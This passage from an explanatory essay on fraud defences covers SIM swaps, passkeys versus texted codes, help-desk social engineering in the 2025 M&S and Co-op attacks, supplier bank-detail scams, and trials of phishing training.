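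A SIM swap defeats the codes that many websites text to customers after they enter a password. The code is meant to show that the person signing in has the right phone, but it proves only that they control the number. Woodward and Gardham explain that a criminal who has made the swap needs only the login details, which he may already have from a phishing email or a data breach. Some accounts are weaker still, because anyone who receives a texted code can choose a new password. Email accounts matter most, since other websites send their password reset links there. Cavaglieri reported in *Sim-swap scammers exploit weak email security, warns Which?* that SIM-swap scammers were also targeting poorly protected email accounts.

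Woodward and Gardham cite a 1,055% rise in unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024. The figure comes from the fraud prevention service Cifas, which reported nearly 3,000 cases that year in *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025). That implies fewer than 300 cases in 2023, so the fraud was growing quickly but was still rare.

The two authors prefer authenticator apps to texted codes. An app generates the codes on the device itself, so someone who takes over the phone number doesn't receive them. They add that the app needs a strong password, and they consider passkeys, which replace passwords, more resistant to phishing. They also ask readers not to complain when a phone company insists on a long list of security questions. This is fair, but their own account of how easily criminals find the answers suggests that the questions are weak protection. *That's Not How A SIM Swap Attack Works* (2025),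 a blog post, points out that a SIM PIN protects only the physical card and doesn't stop a network moving the number to another one.

### Checking the request instead of the wording

Woodward told bank customers in 2012 to hang up and phone back, and this kind of independent verification is now standard advice. Report Fraud's *Protecting yourself from cyber crime and fraud*, a police guide for university students, covers calls and messages that claim to come from the Student Loans Company. If a call or message doesn't feel right, students should break off contact, then log in to their account or use the contact details on the official website. This check works however well criminals write, because they don't control the website or the phone line.

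Phoning to check a request fails if the number came from the message, or if the criminal has taken over the real number through a SIM swap. More often, people probably don't check, because it takes a few minutes and a faultless email may never seem suspicious enough to prompt it. It is therefore safer to check every request of a certain kind, such as for a password or a payment to a new account, than to check only those that look suspicious.

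Suspicion of urgency has a similar weakness. It helps against scammers who hurry people so that they won't stop to check, but many successful scams aren't urgent. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent its staff simulated phishing emails. An email telling recipients that their Outlook account had been suspended fooled only 1.8% of them, while one about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Staff may have learned to distrust alarming messages about their accounts without becoming any warier of routine ones that appear to come from human resources.

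Passkeys depend less on the reader's judgement. When someone sets one up, their device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random number. The owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, the device signs the number with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Woodward and Gardham simplify this by writing that the phone shows the key to the online account, but the private key never goes to the website, so a fake site can't collect it. The browser also ties each passkey to the web address where the owner created it. A reader who misses an "rn" in place of an "m" may still reach the fake page, but the browser won't use the real site's passkey there.

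An authenticator app doesn't offer this protection, because its owner can type the code into a fake page and the criminal can enter it on the real site before it expires. The app protects against SIM swaps but not against a well-run phishing site, while a passkey protects against both.

Criminals can still get round passkeys if the account has an easier way in. Many websites accept a password and a texted code from customers who say they have lost their phone, so a criminal can make the same claim. Malware can also take over an account after its owner has signed in. Passkeys also do not stop people from signing in themselves and sending money to a scammer they believe.

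### Phone calls to the help desk

A company's IT help desk can be another easy way in, because employees ring it when they forget a password. Criminals attacked M&S, the Co-op and Harrods within a few weeks in spring 2025. M&S had to stop taking online orders and faced an estimated £300 million in lost profit. Claims Journal's *M&S, Co-op Cyberattackers Duped IT Help Desks into Resetting Passwords* (2025) cited a report by the technology site BleepingComputer that the attackers had tricked help desks at M&S and the Co-op. Both companies declined to comment. Woodward and Gardham wrote that a SIM swap might have played a part at M&S. Both accounts could be true, since a caller who controls an employee's phone number has a better chance of fooling a help desk.

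Press reports linked the attack on M&S to Scattered Spider, a loose network of young hackers, many of them native English speakers. In The Guardian's *How ‘native English’ Scattered Spider group linked to M&S attack operate* (2025), Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace suggested that staff may lower their guard slightly when a caller sounds familiar. Hackers who claimed the Co-op attack told the BBC they were not Scattered Spider, but they also spoke fluent English. In July, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the three attacks (Krebs on Security, 2025). If the reports about the help desks are right, the attackers got in by talking to people and did not need software to correct their English.

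Woodward's published comments on the attackers concern who they were rather than how to stop them. Later in 2025, Retail Gazette's *M&S hackers suspects in Legal Aid Agency cyber-attack* reported his view that a "convergence of tactics" suggested Scattered Spider had joined forces with another group, ShinyHunters. He thought Scattered Spider often got into a system and ShinyHunters then stole the data and held it to ransom. A director at the security company ReliaQuest thought the groups cooperated when it suited them but had no formal partnership.

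The advice to firms came from people other than Woodward. In the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*, the NCSC urged companies to review how help desks identify staff before resetting passwords, especially senior staff with access to sensitive systems. It also told them to watch for logins at odd hours or from strange places. Lisa Forte of the security firm Red Goat described one idea under discussion, a code word that employees give when they phone to change their login details.

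A code word is better than a question about someone's birthday or manager, which an attacker can answer from LinkedIn, but employees may forget the code word or give it away. The help desk can also ring the employee back on the number in the staff directory, which stops most impostors but not one who has taken over the number. For an administrator who can reset everyone else's password, it would be reasonable to require a manager who knows them to confirm the request, even if this leaves the administrator locked out for an hour.

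### An email with new bank details

Suppose a finance clerk at a furniture maker receives an email that appears to come from a timber supplier she has dealt with for years. It refers to a real order, with £48,000 due on Friday, and gives new bank details. The English is faultless. The supplier may have changed banks. Otherwise the email comes from a criminal, who is either using an address one letter different from the supplier's or has broken into the supplier's mailbox and read the correspondence.

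| What the clerk does | What she learns if the address is a lookalike | What she learns if the criminal is using the real mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for language errors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Looks for unusual urgency | Nothing, because the payment really is due | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Inspects the sender's address | That a letter is wrong, if she notices | Nothing, because the address is genuine |
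| Replies to ask whether the change is real | Nothing, because the criminal answers | Nothing, because the criminal can answer |
| Rings the number in the email | Nothing, if the criminal supplied it | Nothing, if the criminal supplied it |
| Has the bank compare the account name | Possibly that the names don't match | Possibly that the names don't match |
| Rings the number already on file | That the supplier hasn't changed banks | That the supplier hasn't changed banks |

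The bank's check is useful, but a criminal can open an account in a similar name or explain the mismatch in advance. The phone call is the best check, provided the number on file is an old one, because a criminal may have sent a "new" number a month earlier. The clerk should also ask the supplier to read out the new account number. If the clerk asks only whether the details have changed, a supplier that really is changing banks will say yes, even though a criminal with access to its mailbox could have altered the number in its email.

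A passkey on the supplier's account might have kept the criminal out of the mailbox, but one on the clerk's account wouldn't help, because the scam doesn't require her to sign in to anything. At the furniture maker, the most useful safeguard would be a payment system that rejects new bank details until someone has recorded the phone call. A second signature adds little if the second person only reads the same email.

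The clerk should also be able to report the email easily, ideally with a button in the mail program, so that the IT team can look for copies and warn colleagues. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this can work against mass phishing, because some employees report it quickly. It helps less when the criminal has written to only one person. Employees who have already clicked or paid should be able to use the same button, but they will take longer to report mistakes if the firm punishes people for making them.

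### Whether training helps

Many firms also train staff by sending them simulated phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. The San Diego trial tested this on 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one simulated email a month. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, either static or interactive, that gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received. Those who clicked in the control group saw an error page.

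On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 employees sent a phishing email. In the researchers' model, the relative reduction was 9.5%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 14%, so the effect is probably real but small. The choice of email made far more difference, as four of the ten show.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the trained groups |
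|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who hadn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The organisation's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

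Other controlled trials are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people in the trained half of the workforce clicked on at least two emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and Jost found that training worked mainly as a periodic reminder, because employees rarely read the content.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. But this figure comes from one workforce over time, and click rates in San Diego ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email, so a company could see a similar fall just by sending emails that were easier to spot later in the year. More usefully, the paper also reports that new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing.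 They don't yet know what a normal request looks like, so it makes sense to show them early how the firm handles payments and password resets.

Ho and colleagues conclude that organisations with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. They suggest hardware security keys, which prove the owner's identity at sign-in, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Their study covered one organisation and measured clicks, so it provides little evidence on whether a finance clerk can learn to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Phoning first is simpler to teach than recognising a fake email, and a manager can check the payment records to see whether the clerk did it.
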